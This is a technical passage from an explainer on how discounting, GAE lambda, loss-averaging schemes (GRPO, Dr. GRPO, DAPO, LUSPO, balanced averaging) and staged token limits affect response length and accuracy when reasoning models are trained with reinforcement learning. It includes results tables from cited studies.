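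The theory doesn't help much with choosing γ either. The error term can be as large as ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε², where H is the maximum length. For H = 4,096, this is 0.08 at γ = 0.9999, which is tolerable, but 8.4 at γ = 0.999, which is too large to be useful for a quantity that can't exceed 1. Ayoub and colleagues also derive a value of γ that is guaranteed to be close enough to 1, but the required gap between γ and 1 shrinks faster than exponentially with the number of states. A language model's states are all possible texts, so no practical γ would be close enough.

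To choose γ, they trained models with several values, kept those that matched the undiscounted baseline (the same GRPO training with γ = 1) in accuracy on the training problems, and reported the one with the shortest responses. They also kept the model close to a recent version of itself during training, because under a discount it could otherwise learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason.

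| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
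| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13 to 43 per cent shorter, and accuracy mostly stayed the same. The results on GSM8K and MATH are the most reliable because they average over three training runs. The discount probably doesn't account for all of the ten-point gain on AMC 2023. The test is small, and Ayoub and colleagues sometimes gave the discounted model more attempts per prompt, and so more chances to find a right answer, to train both models on a similar number of tokens.

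Discounting was also easier here because the responses were short. They averaged at most about 1,300 tokens, and the training limits ranged from 786 to 4,096. A γ that takes a few per cent off the reward for a 500-token response would remove most of the reward for a 20,000-token one. In a separate series of experiments on GSM8K with a smaller model, lower values of γ reliably shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy, as the 80-and-82-per-cent example would suggest.

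### Discounting the credit of each token

Yeo and colleagues got much worse results from discounting. They used PPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on long responses from another reasoning model, and gave the cosine reward and the repetition penalty separate discount factors. In the table, the discount factor for the repetition penalty is fixed at 0.99, and only the discount factor for the cosine reward varies.

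| γ on the cosine reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

Training with γ = 0.99 left the model worse on all four tests than before. As γ fell, the model used the word "alternatively" more often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was switching to another approach. The model also abandoned approaches that did not lead to an answer quickly. Yeo and colleagues suspect that too few tokens before the correct answer received any reward, so training undervalued the intermediate steps that made the answer possible. They compare the effect to a failure to delay gratification.

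The values of γ were low for long reasoning. At 0.99 a reward loses half its weight over 69 tokens, and at 0.999 over 693. The way Yeo and colleagues applied γ also matters. Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward by γᴷ once and give the result to every token in the response. Yeo and colleagues discount the reward for each token according to its distance from the end, as in the textbook return γ^(T−t)·R for token t of T. At γ = 0.999, a decision 5,000 tokens before the answer gets 0.7 per cent of the reward, while the last line of the derivation gets nearly all of it.

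Two different updates are both called discounting. If the aim is to maximize the expected value of γ^(T−1)·R, the exact gradient gives every token the same multiplier, γ^(T−1)·R. The other update gives token t the multiplier γ^(T−t)·R, which omits a factor of γ^(t−1) that would have scaled down the later tokens to match the earlier ones. As a result, it prefers short successes to long ones and also credits each success mainly to the tokens just before it.

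The experiment is therefore better evidence about credit than about a preference for brevity. It says little about what would happen if developers of long-reasoning models discounted the reward as a whole. (The reward being discounted also included −10 for wrong and truncated responses, so a lower γ weakened the warning to early tokens that a response was heading for the limit.)

Local credit assignment can help when specific tokens cause the problem, as with repeated phrases. Yeo and colleagues subtract the repetition penalty at the tokens that repeat a phrase. With γ = 1 on the cosine reward, discounting the repetition penalty at 0.999 instead of leaving it undiscounted raised the MATH-500 score from 55.7 to 58.0 per cent and improved two of the other three test scores, but AIME fell from 5.0 to 4.6 per cent.

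### The separate decay from λ

In PPO, the λ of generalized advantage estimation can also reduce the credit of early tokens, even when γ is 1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.95 as a common value, and Fan and colleagues used the same one. With λ at 0.95, changes in the critic's estimate more than about 100 tokens after a given token hardly count towards that token's credit.

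Whether λ acts as a discount depends on the critic's accuracy. Suppose the critic's estimates are exactly right and a token raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent. The estimate immediately rises by 0.1, and that change gets full weight. Later changes average out to zero, so λ affects the noise in the update but not its direction. A decision made 10,000 tokens before the answer therefore still gets the correct credit on average.

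If the critic instead gives the same estimate v for every unfinished text, the estimate doesn't change until the reward R arrives, and a token n places before the end gets credit λⁿ(R − v). Credit then decays as it would with a per-token discount of 0.95, so only the last few dozen tokens get much of it. A real critic is somewhere in between. By contrast, a γ below 1 lowers the value of late successes however good the critic is, because an accurate critic then learns to predict discounted rewards.

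Fatemi and colleagues argue that λ also affects response length. They show that when λ is below 1 and PPO averages the loss over the T tokens of a response, the average loss is roughly proportional to −R/(T(1 − λ)), where R here is the final reward minus the critic's last estimate. When R is negative, the loss gets smaller as T grows, so they conclude that PPO favors longer responses when the model fails and shorter ones when it succeeds. In a test on four competition problems that a small model could never solve, the loss fell as responses got longer.

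The approximation nearly assumes the uninformative critic just described. It treats changes in the critic's estimate before the last token as an error of up to about ε/(1 − λ), where ε is now the largest such change. If the estimate rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a response of 10,000 tokens, it changes by 0.0001 per token. With λ = 0.95, the error bound is then 0.002, as large as the main term would be with R = 1. The argument is therefore most convincing when the critic has learned little, which may well be so when every attempt fails. Fatemi and colleagues warn that setting γ below 1 adds errors of its own to the critic's estimates, and they recommend adjusting λ instead. Yeo and colleagues set λ to 1, so the decay of credit in their experiment came from γ alone.

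### When a penalty acts like a discount

Over a short range of lengths, a discount reduces the reward for a correct answer almost linearly, so it resembles a small cost per token. Ayoub and colleagues therefore extend their theory to small per-token penalties. The match isn't exact, because a per-token cost also applies to wrong answers. With a very small cost, training would still put accuracy first, but among the most accurate policies it would select the one with the shortest responses overall, whereas a discount would select the one with the shortest correct answers.

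*DAPO*'s ramp is a per-token penalty of this kind, but it isn't small, and it differs most from a discount on hard problems. With rewards of 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9999, generating 1,000 more tokens raises the expected return only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10.5 per cent of its current value. That is 2.1 percentage points for a problem the model solves 20 per cent of the time, and 8.4 points for one it solves 80 per cent of the time. Inside the ramp, the threshold is 12.2 points for both. A discount therefore penalises extra tokens less where success is rare. So does LASER's bonus, because in both cases length affects the reward only when the answer is correct.

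The position of a token also matters under the ramp but not under the discount. Suppose a model can raise its chance of being right from 70 to 75 per cent by checking its work for 2,000 tokens. With γ = 0.9999, the check is not worthwhile whether the model has written 5,000 tokens or 17,000, because the chance would have to reach 85.5 per cent to offset the discount. Under *DAPO*'s penalty, the check is worthwhile after 5,000 tokens because it incurs no penalty. After 17,000 tokens, it increases the penalty by 0.49 but raises the expected reward for correctness by only 0.1.

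A discount alone also never reduces the reward for a late success to zero. At γ = 0.9999, a correct answer at token 30,000 would still earn 5 per cent of its full reward if the budget allowed a response that long. *DAPO* gives full reward to a correct answer within the first 16,384 tokens and no reward if the answer would have come after token 20,480.

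## How does averaging the loss over tokens change the pressure on length?

Overlong penalties and discounts affect response length by changing the reward. How the loss is averaged can also affect length, even when the reward depends only on correctness. Each response has one advantage, but the loss has a term for every token, so these terms must be combined across responses of very different lengths. The original GRPO averages within each response and then across the group, so a token in a longer response gets less weight.

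### Dividing by the length of the response

For a group of G responses, where response i has T_i tokens and the advantage A_i, GRPO maximizes

J = (1/G) · Σ_i (1/T_i) · Σ_t A_i · ρ_(i,t)

Here ρ is the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when sampled. The full formula also clips ρ, which limits how far one update can go. At the start of an update every ρ is 1, so each token of response i has weight A_i / (G · T_i).

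If two wrong responses, one of 500 tokens and one of 20,000, both have an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −1/500 (−0.002) in the short response and −1/20,000 (−0.00005) in the long one, apart from the common factor 1/G. If both responses made the same mistake in their first line, the tokens containing it would be penalized 40 times as much in the short response. Likewise, each token of a correct 500-token solution gets 40 times as much reinforcement as each token of a correct 20,000-token solution. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, conclude that GRPO favors short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones.

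Fatemi and colleagues object that this reasoning ignores the numerator, which also grows because a longer response has more terms in its sum. They are right about the total, since 500 terms of −0.002 and 20,000 terms of −0.00005 both add up to −1. But the model generates one token at a time, and each token in the long response gets a fortieth of the weight of a token in the short one.

### Why this is a bias in the update

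Response averaging changes the direction in which training moves the model, but not the reward. Two correct answers still score 1 each, whatever their lengths, and the expected reward is still the probability of success. Liu, Chen and colleagues show that the exact gradient of the expected reward adds up the tokens' contributions and multiplies the total by the response's advantage, without dividing by length.

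It's possible to work out what the divided version follows instead. Let b be the group's mean reward, treat it as fixed, and ignore the division by the standard deviation. If the responses come from the current model, the average update is the gradient of the expected value of

(R − b) / T

This unintended effect resembles that of the cosine reward of Yeo and colleagues, which was designed to favor short correct answers over long ones and long wrong answers over short ones.

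Suppose the baseline b is 0.5 and a model has written 1,000 tokens of an attempt that has a 20 per cent chance of being right, whether it answers now or continues to token 20,000. Answering now is worth (0.2 − 0.5)/1,000, or −0.0003, and continuing is worth (0.2 − 0.5)/20,000, or −0.000015. Training therefore favors continuing, although both choices have the same expected reward. If the chance is 80 per cent either way, the signs flip and training favors answering at once. At 50 per cent, both choices are worth zero. Training therefore puts no net pressure on length if the model can't tell good attempts from bad ones and extra tokens don't affect accuracy.

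The bias can also reduce accuracy for a while. If answering now gives a 70 per cent chance of being correct and continuing to token 20,000 gives 90 per cent, the two choices are worth 0.0002 and 0.00002, so training reinforces the less accurate one. This lasts until the group's mean reward passes about 69 per cent, after which continuing is worth more.

Response averaging has no effect on a group in which every answer is correct, because every advantage is zero and stays zero when divided by the length. A length penalty in the reward can still affect such a group.

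### The diluted penalty for truncation

A truncated response uses the whole generation budget, so it has the largest possible T and the smallest penalty per token. This weakens the incentive to finish that a zero score would otherwise create.

The earlier derivation for truncated responses assumed that length did not affect a response's weight. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the weight on finishing was 0.5, of which 0.2 came from rewarding finished responses and 0.3 from penalizing truncated ones. Suppose finished responses have 4,000 tokens each and the limit is 8,000. Truncated responses are then twice as long as finished ones, so response averaging halves the penalty part relative to the reward part. The weight on finishing falls to 0.35, while the weight on accuracy stays at 0.6. Raising the limit alone to 16,000 would lower the weight on finishing to 0.275.

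As the token limit grows relative to the length of the finished responses, the weight on finishing approaches 0.2, the same weight that results from masking truncated responses but keeping them in the baseline. Under response averaging, scoring truncated responses zero may therefore be much closer to overlong filtering than one would expect from the reward function.

*DAPO* reports that response averaging did not effectively penalize gibberish and repetition in very long samples, and that there were unhealthy increases in both entropy and response length.

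### Token averaging and division by a constant

*DAPO* replaces the two-stage average with a single average over all the tokens in the group:

J = (1/N) · Σ_i Σ_t A_i · ρ_(i,t), where N = Σ_i T_i

With token averaging, a pattern that raises or lowers the reward gets the same encouragement or discouragement per token in a short response as in a long one.

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant C:

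J = (1/G) · Σ_i (1/C) · Σ_t A_i · ρ_(i,t)

They suggest the generation budget as one possible C. The budget then sets only the overall size of the update, so doubling it halves the weight of every token. Other constants would also work but would change the size of the gradient. Fatemi and colleagues note that removing the length from the denominator can make the loss 1,000 to 30,000 times larger, but dividing by a constant of about the same size as the length largely avoids this. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model.

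The table compares the divisors using the four responses from the first section. It gives each token's weight in millionths, with the same advantages of +1 and −1 throughout.

| Response | Tokens | Response averaging | Token averaging | Constant divisor of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 400 | +625 | +65 | +31 |
| B, correct | 6,000 | +42 | +65 | +31 |
| C, wrong | 900 | −278 | −65 | −31 |
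| D, truncated | 8,000 | −31 | −65 | −31 |

Under response averaging, a token in the wrong answer C gets about nine times the penalty of one in the truncated response D. The other two methods penalise both tokens equally, which raises D's share of the group's total weight from 25 to 52 per cent.

Token averaging still depends on length in one respect, because N changes with the sample. If D had run to 20,000 tokens, every weight in the token-averaging column would have dropped from 65 to 37, including those of the correct answers. One very long response therefore reduces how much the model learns from the rest of its group. Averaging over a large batch makes this effect small, and dividing by a constant removes it.

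*DAPO* reports that token averaging added only one point in its ablation but was more valuable for making training stable and the growth in length healthier.

### What happened when Dr. GRPO removed the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, with the original GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Both runs used questions from the MATH dataset and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They tested the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks.

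Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. When the reward began improving more slowly, GRPO continued to lengthen its responses, while Dr. GRPO kept their length under control. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, and its accuracy held up. A comparison on a Llama model with three billion parameters gave similar results. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss function caused some of the growth in length that others had read as emerging reasoning ability. It does not explain all of the growth, since responses also lengthened during training with their corrected method.

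The experiment changes the length term and drops the standard deviation at the same time. Dropping the standard deviation shifts weight between easy and hard questions, which could also affect length. The result for wrong answers fits the prediction for the length term well, but a run that changed only that term would have been a cleaner test.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also inspected five open-source implementations of PPO: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. PPO's formula sums over tokens, but all five divided the loss by response length, a practice that predates GRPO. The researchers suspect the habit comes from pretraining, where developers pack text into fixed-length blocks and the divisor is therefore constant. Two of the five projects had reported growing response lengths as a sign of better reasoning. Because both used PPO, readers could easily have assumed that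 GRPO's bias didn't apply to these projects.

### Does token averaging have a bias of its own?

Wrong answers are usually longer than right ones. Under token averaging they therefore supply more of the update, as in the table, where the failures have 8,900 tokens and the successes 6,400. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this a systematic negative bias. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call it sign-length coupling and propose to average over the tokens of the right answers and of the wrong answers separately. If k of the G responses are right, their objective is

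J = (k/G) · (average over tokens of right answers) + ((G − k)/G) · (average over tokens of wrong answers)

In the example, each token in a right answer gets a weight of +78 millionths, and each token in a wrong answer gets −56 millionths. Within each group, a token's weight no longer depends on the answer's length, and the two groups balance.

"Bias" is a questionable word for what balanced averaging corrects. The exact gradient also sums over tokens, so it gives long wrong answers the same extra weight relative to short right ones, as does Dr. GRPO with its constant divisor. When the responses come from the current model, the excess negative weight adds noise but does not shift the average update, because its effects on all the possible next tokens cancel over many samples. Balanced averaging, however, departs from the exact gradient. Its benefit, if any, probably comes from lower noise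 or from better behavior when the software reuses a batch for several updates.

*Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* corrects the imbalance by subtracting a mean over all tokens instead of over responses. If every token starts with its response's score, right answers in the example get about +1.18 per token and wrong ones −0.85, and the positive and negative totals cancel. This shift in baseline barely changes the average update in a large sample, so it is the more conservative correction.

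Huang and colleagues also present the training loss as evidence. It drifted far above zero under token averaging but stayed close to zero under the other two methods. Much of this is arithmetic. In the example, when every ρ is 1, the loss under token averaging is −(6,400 − 8,900)/15,300, or +0.16. Under response averaging and balanced averaging it is exactly zero, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. The drift confirms that wrong answers were longer, but it isn't a sign that training was going wrong.

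The accuracy results are better evidence. Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, with maximum lengths of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, and averaged accuracy over six mathematics and programming benchmarks:

| Training data and model | Measured at | Response averaging | Token averaging | Balanced averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Peak | 35.8% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
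| | Last step | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | Peak | 49.5% | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| | Last step | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Peak | 34.1% | 35.4% | 34.2% |
| | Last step | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | Peak | 48.1% | 48.4% | 48.8% |
| | Last step | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Balanced averaging had the highest final score in three of the four runs, by 2.1 points in one but only about 0.3 in the other two. It had the highest peak score in only two runs.

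Of the two standard methods, token averaging did better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in three of four measurements, and response averaging did better for Qwen3-1.7B in three of four. Huang and colleagues explain this by the lengths of the responses. Lengths varied more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which makes equal weight per response more harmful. For Qwen3-1.7B, the length gap between right and wrong answers was larger, which makes token averaging more lopsided. The explanation is plausible, but two models are a small sample.

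### When the software clips whole responses

Removing the division by length made wrong answers shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiment, but the same correction made responses longer in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026).

They start from GSPO, or Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a variant of GRPO that is more stable for models in which different tokens activate different parts of the network. GSPO replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response:

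s_i = (probability of response i now / probability when sampled)^(1/T_i)

The exponent brings back the division by length, since the gradient of s_i contains a factor of 1/T_i. GSPO also clips whole responses, so a response stops contributing entirely once s_i has moved too far in the direction of the update. With the looser upper limit that many developers use, this removes more wrong responses than right ones. Right responses then dominate the update, and the division by length favors the short ones among them.

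Liu, Yin and colleagues multiply each response's term by its length, which cancels the 1/length factor. They call the result LUSPO and compare it with GSPO on two text models, with a 32,768-token limit and a small overlong penalty for both methods.

| Model | Method | Average length | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
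| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Responses were 51 and 63 per cent longer under LUSPO, and accuracy was higher in every comparison. The 17-point gain on AIME 2025 is large for such a small change to the formula. Some of the gain may come from LUSPO multiplying the loss by thousands, although the optimizer in these runs rescales gradients, which should cancel most of that effect.

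The results of Dr. GRPO and LUSPO are compatible, because dividing the loss by response length favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones, and the net effect depends on which group carries more weight. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe a possible bias toward brevity, while Liu, Chen and colleagues emphasize the growth of wrong answers. In a comparison on a vision-language model where only the loss function differed, GRPO lengthened responses and GSPO shortened them. Liu, Yin and colleagues think the bias matters little in GRPO, where right and wrong answers contribute about equally, and much more in GSPO.

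Response length also depends on the training problems. When harder mathematics problems were added to the vision-language model's training data, responses grew even under GSPO. The benefit of longer reasoning on those problems evidently outweighed the bias.

### Do wrong answers make responses longer?

Fatemi and colleagues argue more broadly that, even with γ = 1 and no reward for length, responses grow during training mainly because the model often fails. As the previous section described, they proved that in PPO the average loss after a failure is smaller for longer responses if λ is below 1 and the critic's estimate changes little from token to token. At λ = 1, length disappears from the main term of their formula.

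That last result concerns the total loss of a response, so it has the same limitation as their objection to Dr. GRPO. Each token's weight still contains 1/T when λ is 1. An accurate critic is a better safeguard. In the example of the attempt going badly, it would already predict a 20 per cent chance of success, so neither answering nor rambling would have an advantage, and dividing by length would change nothing. The push toward longer failures depends on a baseline that does not change with how the attempt is going, such as GRPO's group mean.

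For GRPO they prove that when a finished response is wrong, lowering the probability of its end-of-sequence token reduces the loss. The proof holds for any divisor, but it covers only one token of one response, with all earlier tokens fixed. The same update also lowers the probability of every other token in wrong responses, including the tokens that kept a long response going. A truncated response has no end-of-sequence token, so penalizing it leaves more probability for stopping. If stopping and continuing have the same chance of success, these effects cancel on average in the exact gradient. Response averaging favors continuing when that chance is below the group's mean.

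Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, likewise attribute the growth in length to giving every token the same advantage and then scaling by length. By the same reasoning, only the scaling systematically pushes on length. Giving every token the same advantage is consistent with the exact gradient for a terminal reward, though it adds noise.

In a PPO test on four problems that the model always failed, Fatemi and colleagues found that longer responses had lower loss. This correlation can't establish that minimizing the loss drives length, although they treat it as direct evidence. Every response earned the same reward of −0.5, so their formula gives longer responses a lower loss whatever made them longer. When they trained on the same kind of problem with GRPO, only the penalty for departing from the original model remained, and outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens,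 although the plot tracks the shortest response rather than the average.

They also trained on three sets of AIME problems that the model solved 16, 25 and 37.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose and responses got shorter in all three, under both PPO and GRPO. This fits their view that success leads to shorter responses, but it would also happen if the model's better methods were shorter.

Wrong answers can be long without any push from the loss. Fatemi and colleagues measured the average length of right and wrong answers, including for Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model:

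| Model | Test | Right answers (tokens) | Wrong answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | MATH-500 | 529 | 1,107 |
| | AIME 2024 | 932 | 1,333 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 3,204 | 10,436 |
| | AIME 2024 | 6,953 | 14,576 |

Both right and wrong answers are longer on AIME, the harder test. Some of the length gap between right and wrong answers within each test must therefore come from difficulty, because hard problems need more text and also account for more of the failures. As a model masters the easier problems during training, its remaining failures come from harder ones, so the training curve for the average length of wrong answers can rise even if the model's answers to any given problem don't get longer. This is less of a concern for the Dr. GRPO comparison, because both runs used the same questions and reached similar accuracy.

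Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained models with GRPO on only the right answers, only the wrong ones, or both. Training on wrong answers alone nearly matched training on both. With 32,768 tokens at test time, their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.0 per cent on AIME 2024 after training on wrong answers alone, 36.4 per cent after training on both, and 34.0 per cent after training on right answers alone. They checked whether GRPO's length bias affected their conclusions and report that it did not. Those conclusions are about accuracy and robustness, so the check doesn't rule out an effect on length.

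Their results include an indirect test. They trained with a limit of 8,192 tokens and measured how much accuracy each model lost on AIME 2024 when they imposed the same limit at test time. The model trained on right answers lost 3.8 points and the one trained on wrong answers lost 5.3, so learning from failures left the model more dependent on long responses than learning from successes did. But the original model lost 9.6 points, so training on failures alone still reduced the need for length, even with response averaging. This is probably because many of those failures were truncated responses, and the penalty on them, though diluted, still pushed the model to finish.

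## What happens when the token limit is raised?

If a token limit determines how long a model reasons, raising the limit should change the length of its responses. A developer can raise it partway through training, so that long correct responses start to earn reward again, to see whether the model can unlearn the effects of the short limit. Raising it only at test time, when the model no longer learns, shows whether those effects persist under the higher limit.

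### Staged limits began as a way to save computation

Raising the limit in stages comes from DeepScaleR, the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that Wang and colleagues later used as their starting point. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who developed it, wanted to reduce the computing time that training required. Their run took 3,800 hours on A100 processors, whereas they estimate that repeating DeepSeek-R1's training, with about 8,000 steps and a limit of at least 32,000 tokens, would take 70,000 hours or more even for a model this small.

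Shorter responses explain only part of the saving. The DeepScaleR run also took between four and five times fewer steps, about 1,750 according to *FastCuRL* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), and each step used roughly a quarter as much compute.

The model card for Agentica's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview* describes three stages. The limit was 8,000 tokens up to step 1,040, 16,000 up to step 1,520 and 24,000 after that. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stood at about 33, 38 and 43 per cent at the end of the three stages. (The card also gives 43 per cent for the end of the second stage, but it has the third stage starting from 38, and the later card for Agentica's *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview* confirms 38.)

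These scores rise with the limit, but they don't show how much of the gain it caused. No comparison run kept the limit fixed, and the number of attempts per prompt doubled from 8 to 16 when the limit first rose. Some of the gain may also come from fewer answers being cut off, rather than from learning. The starting model scores 28.8 per cent in the final evaluation but 22.9 at step 0, presumably because the tests during training used the 8,000-token limit and cut off some of its answers.

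Other developers soon adopted the scheme, for example in *MiroMind-M1* (2025), an open mathematics model. The paper argues that a short first stage speeds up training and teaches concise answers, and that the limit must rise later because complex problems need longer reasoning. This assumes that a model that has learned to be brief can learn to write at length again.

### A short start compared with a fixed limit

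He et al. tested that assumption while developing Skywork-OR1. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B twice, changing only the token limit. One run had a limit of 16,000 tokens throughout, while the other had a limit of 8,000 until step 540 and 16,000 afterward.

Both runs ended at about 60 per cent on AIME 2024. In the staged run, response length and accuracy began to rise as soon as the limit did, and accuracy caught up with the fixed run within roughly 500 steps. The staged run also took about 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps. Gholipour and colleagues define the efficiency of such methods as the resources needed to reach a given quality. The short first stage was efficient by that standard, because the staged run reached about the same accuracy in less time.

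Some of the immediate rise may have required no learning. When the limit goes up, responses that would have been cut off at token 8,000 continue, and some of them reach a correct answer, so average length and accuracy increase even if the model behaves exactly as before. This can't explain a rise that continues for hundreds of training steps, so the model must also have learned to use the extra tokens.

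This result is limited to one pair of runs and an exam with few problems, and two models with the same average score may solve different problems. He et al. also kept the model's output varied by gradually increasing an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below a target of 0.2. A model that still tries several approaches at the end of the short-limit stage has more approaches to build on once the limit rises.

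### When a higher limit brings little

*R-Horizon* (2025) followed the Skywork recipe, raising the token limit in stages from 8,000 to 16,000 to 32,000. In the last stage, responses became much longer, but accuracy did not improve substantially on single problems or on two problems combined into one query. That stage lasted only 280 steps, so accuracy might have improved with more training.

Song and colleagues found that a higher limit could even give slightly lower accuracy. They started from the same model as DeepScaleR, trained it in three stages with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 24,000 tokens, and then tried different limits for a fourth stage. They trained the best of the resulting models for a fifth stage, again trying different limits. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with a limit of 32,768 tokens in every test.

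| Added stage | Limit in that stage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 16,000 | 57.5% |
| | 24,000 | 56.5% |
| | 32,000 | 56.6% |
| Fifth, after a fourth at 16,000 | 8,000 | 53.5% |
| | 16,000 | 56.7% |
| | 24,000 | 55.6% |

They suggest that 16,000 tokens may be close to a "sweet spot" for this model. In their account, the early short stage shortens and improves the reasoning, the longer stages let the model explore harder problems but also teach it to repeat itself, and returning to a shorter limit removes the repetition.

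The one-point advantage of 16,000 tokens over 24,000 is too small to be conclusive. Another stage at 16,000 tokens lowered the average by 0.8 points, so further training alone can shift the score by nearly as much. Other settings mattered more, as accuracy reached 61.6 per cent when Song and colleagues kept the 16,000-token limit in the fifth stage, removed the entropy bonus and the penalty for departing from the reference model, and trained for longer. The drop to 53.5 per cent at 8,000 tokens is harder to dismiss. The model could use 32,768 tokens in the test, so the drop came from what it had learned in the short stage.

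This model also left most of its 24,000-token limit unused, since its responses averaged 6,000 to 7,000 tokens in the third stage. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in other models. Responses from Light-R1, another open reasoning model, settled at about 9,000 tokens under a 24,000-token limit. Those in *DAPO* settled at around 5,000, far below the point where its length penalty begins. Once most responses end well before the limit, raising it affects only the longest ones.

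Those longest responses can also make training unstable. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) raised its large reasoning model's limit in steps to 80,000 tokens, and training became unstable late in each stage. The paper reports that wrong responses grew much faster than right ones and often reached the new limit first. The last part of the window therefore contained mostly text from wrong responses, and large negative updates accumulated there. To stabilize training, the developers stopped generation when they detected repetition, changed how they averaged the loss and restricted the size of updates.

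### Fixed limits of 14,000 and 32,000 tokens

Khatri and colleagues provide a larger comparison, though they did not raise the limit during a run. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with about 14,000 tokens per response and again with about 32,000, forcing an answer from responses that ran too long. To compare runs at different amounts of computation, they fitted each with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

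Here C is the computation spent so far, R₀ is the initial accuracy, and A is the accuracy the curve approaches as C grows. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises.

With the higher limit, the model improved more slowly at first, but A was higher, and it eventually overtook the lower-limit run on both held-out training problems and AIME 2024. In a hypothetical example of this reversal, both runs start at 30 per cent. The short-limit run has A = 60 per cent, C_mid = 2,000 hours and B = 2, and the long-limit run has A = 65 per cent, C_mid = 4,000 hours and B = 1.5. After 2,000 hours, the short-limit run is at 45 per cent and the long-limit run is at 39 per cent. After 16,000 hours, the short-limit run is at just under 60 per cent and the long-limit run is at 61 per cent.

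A developer who compared the two limits early would therefore choose the wrong one for a long run. A staged limit is meant to combine the fast start of the shorter limit with the higher ceiling of the longer one. Khatri and colleagues partly support this plan by showing that the final limit matters, but we can't tell from a model trained at 14,000 tokens throughout whether a later switch to 32,000 would have given it the same ceiling. If they also tested each model with its own training limit, part of the difference in A would come from the longer limit during testing.

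### Raising the limit only at test time

After the 8,000-token training stage, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's responses to an exam were less than half as long as before training, even with 32,000 tokens available, and its accuracy was about the same. In later training stages, its responses to the same exam grew longer again and its accuracy rose.

Equal accuracy doesn't quite prove that shortening the reasoning did no harm. The model had also trained on mathematics for hundreds of steps, which should have improved its answers and could have hidden a loss from the shorter reasoning. The model trained at 16,000 tokens from the start would be a fairer comparison than the original model, if both trained models were given the 32,000-token test after the same number of steps.

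In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 100 text-based games with a limit of 4,096 tokens per turn. They then tested it with various output limits on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of logic, algebra and other puzzles.

| Output limit in the test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
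| 2,000 | 21.2% | 23.4% | 2.2 |
| 8,000 | 44.1% | 53.3% | 9.2 |
| 16,000 | 54.2% | 62.6% | 8.4 |
| 32,000 | 56.0% | 63.5% | 7.4 |

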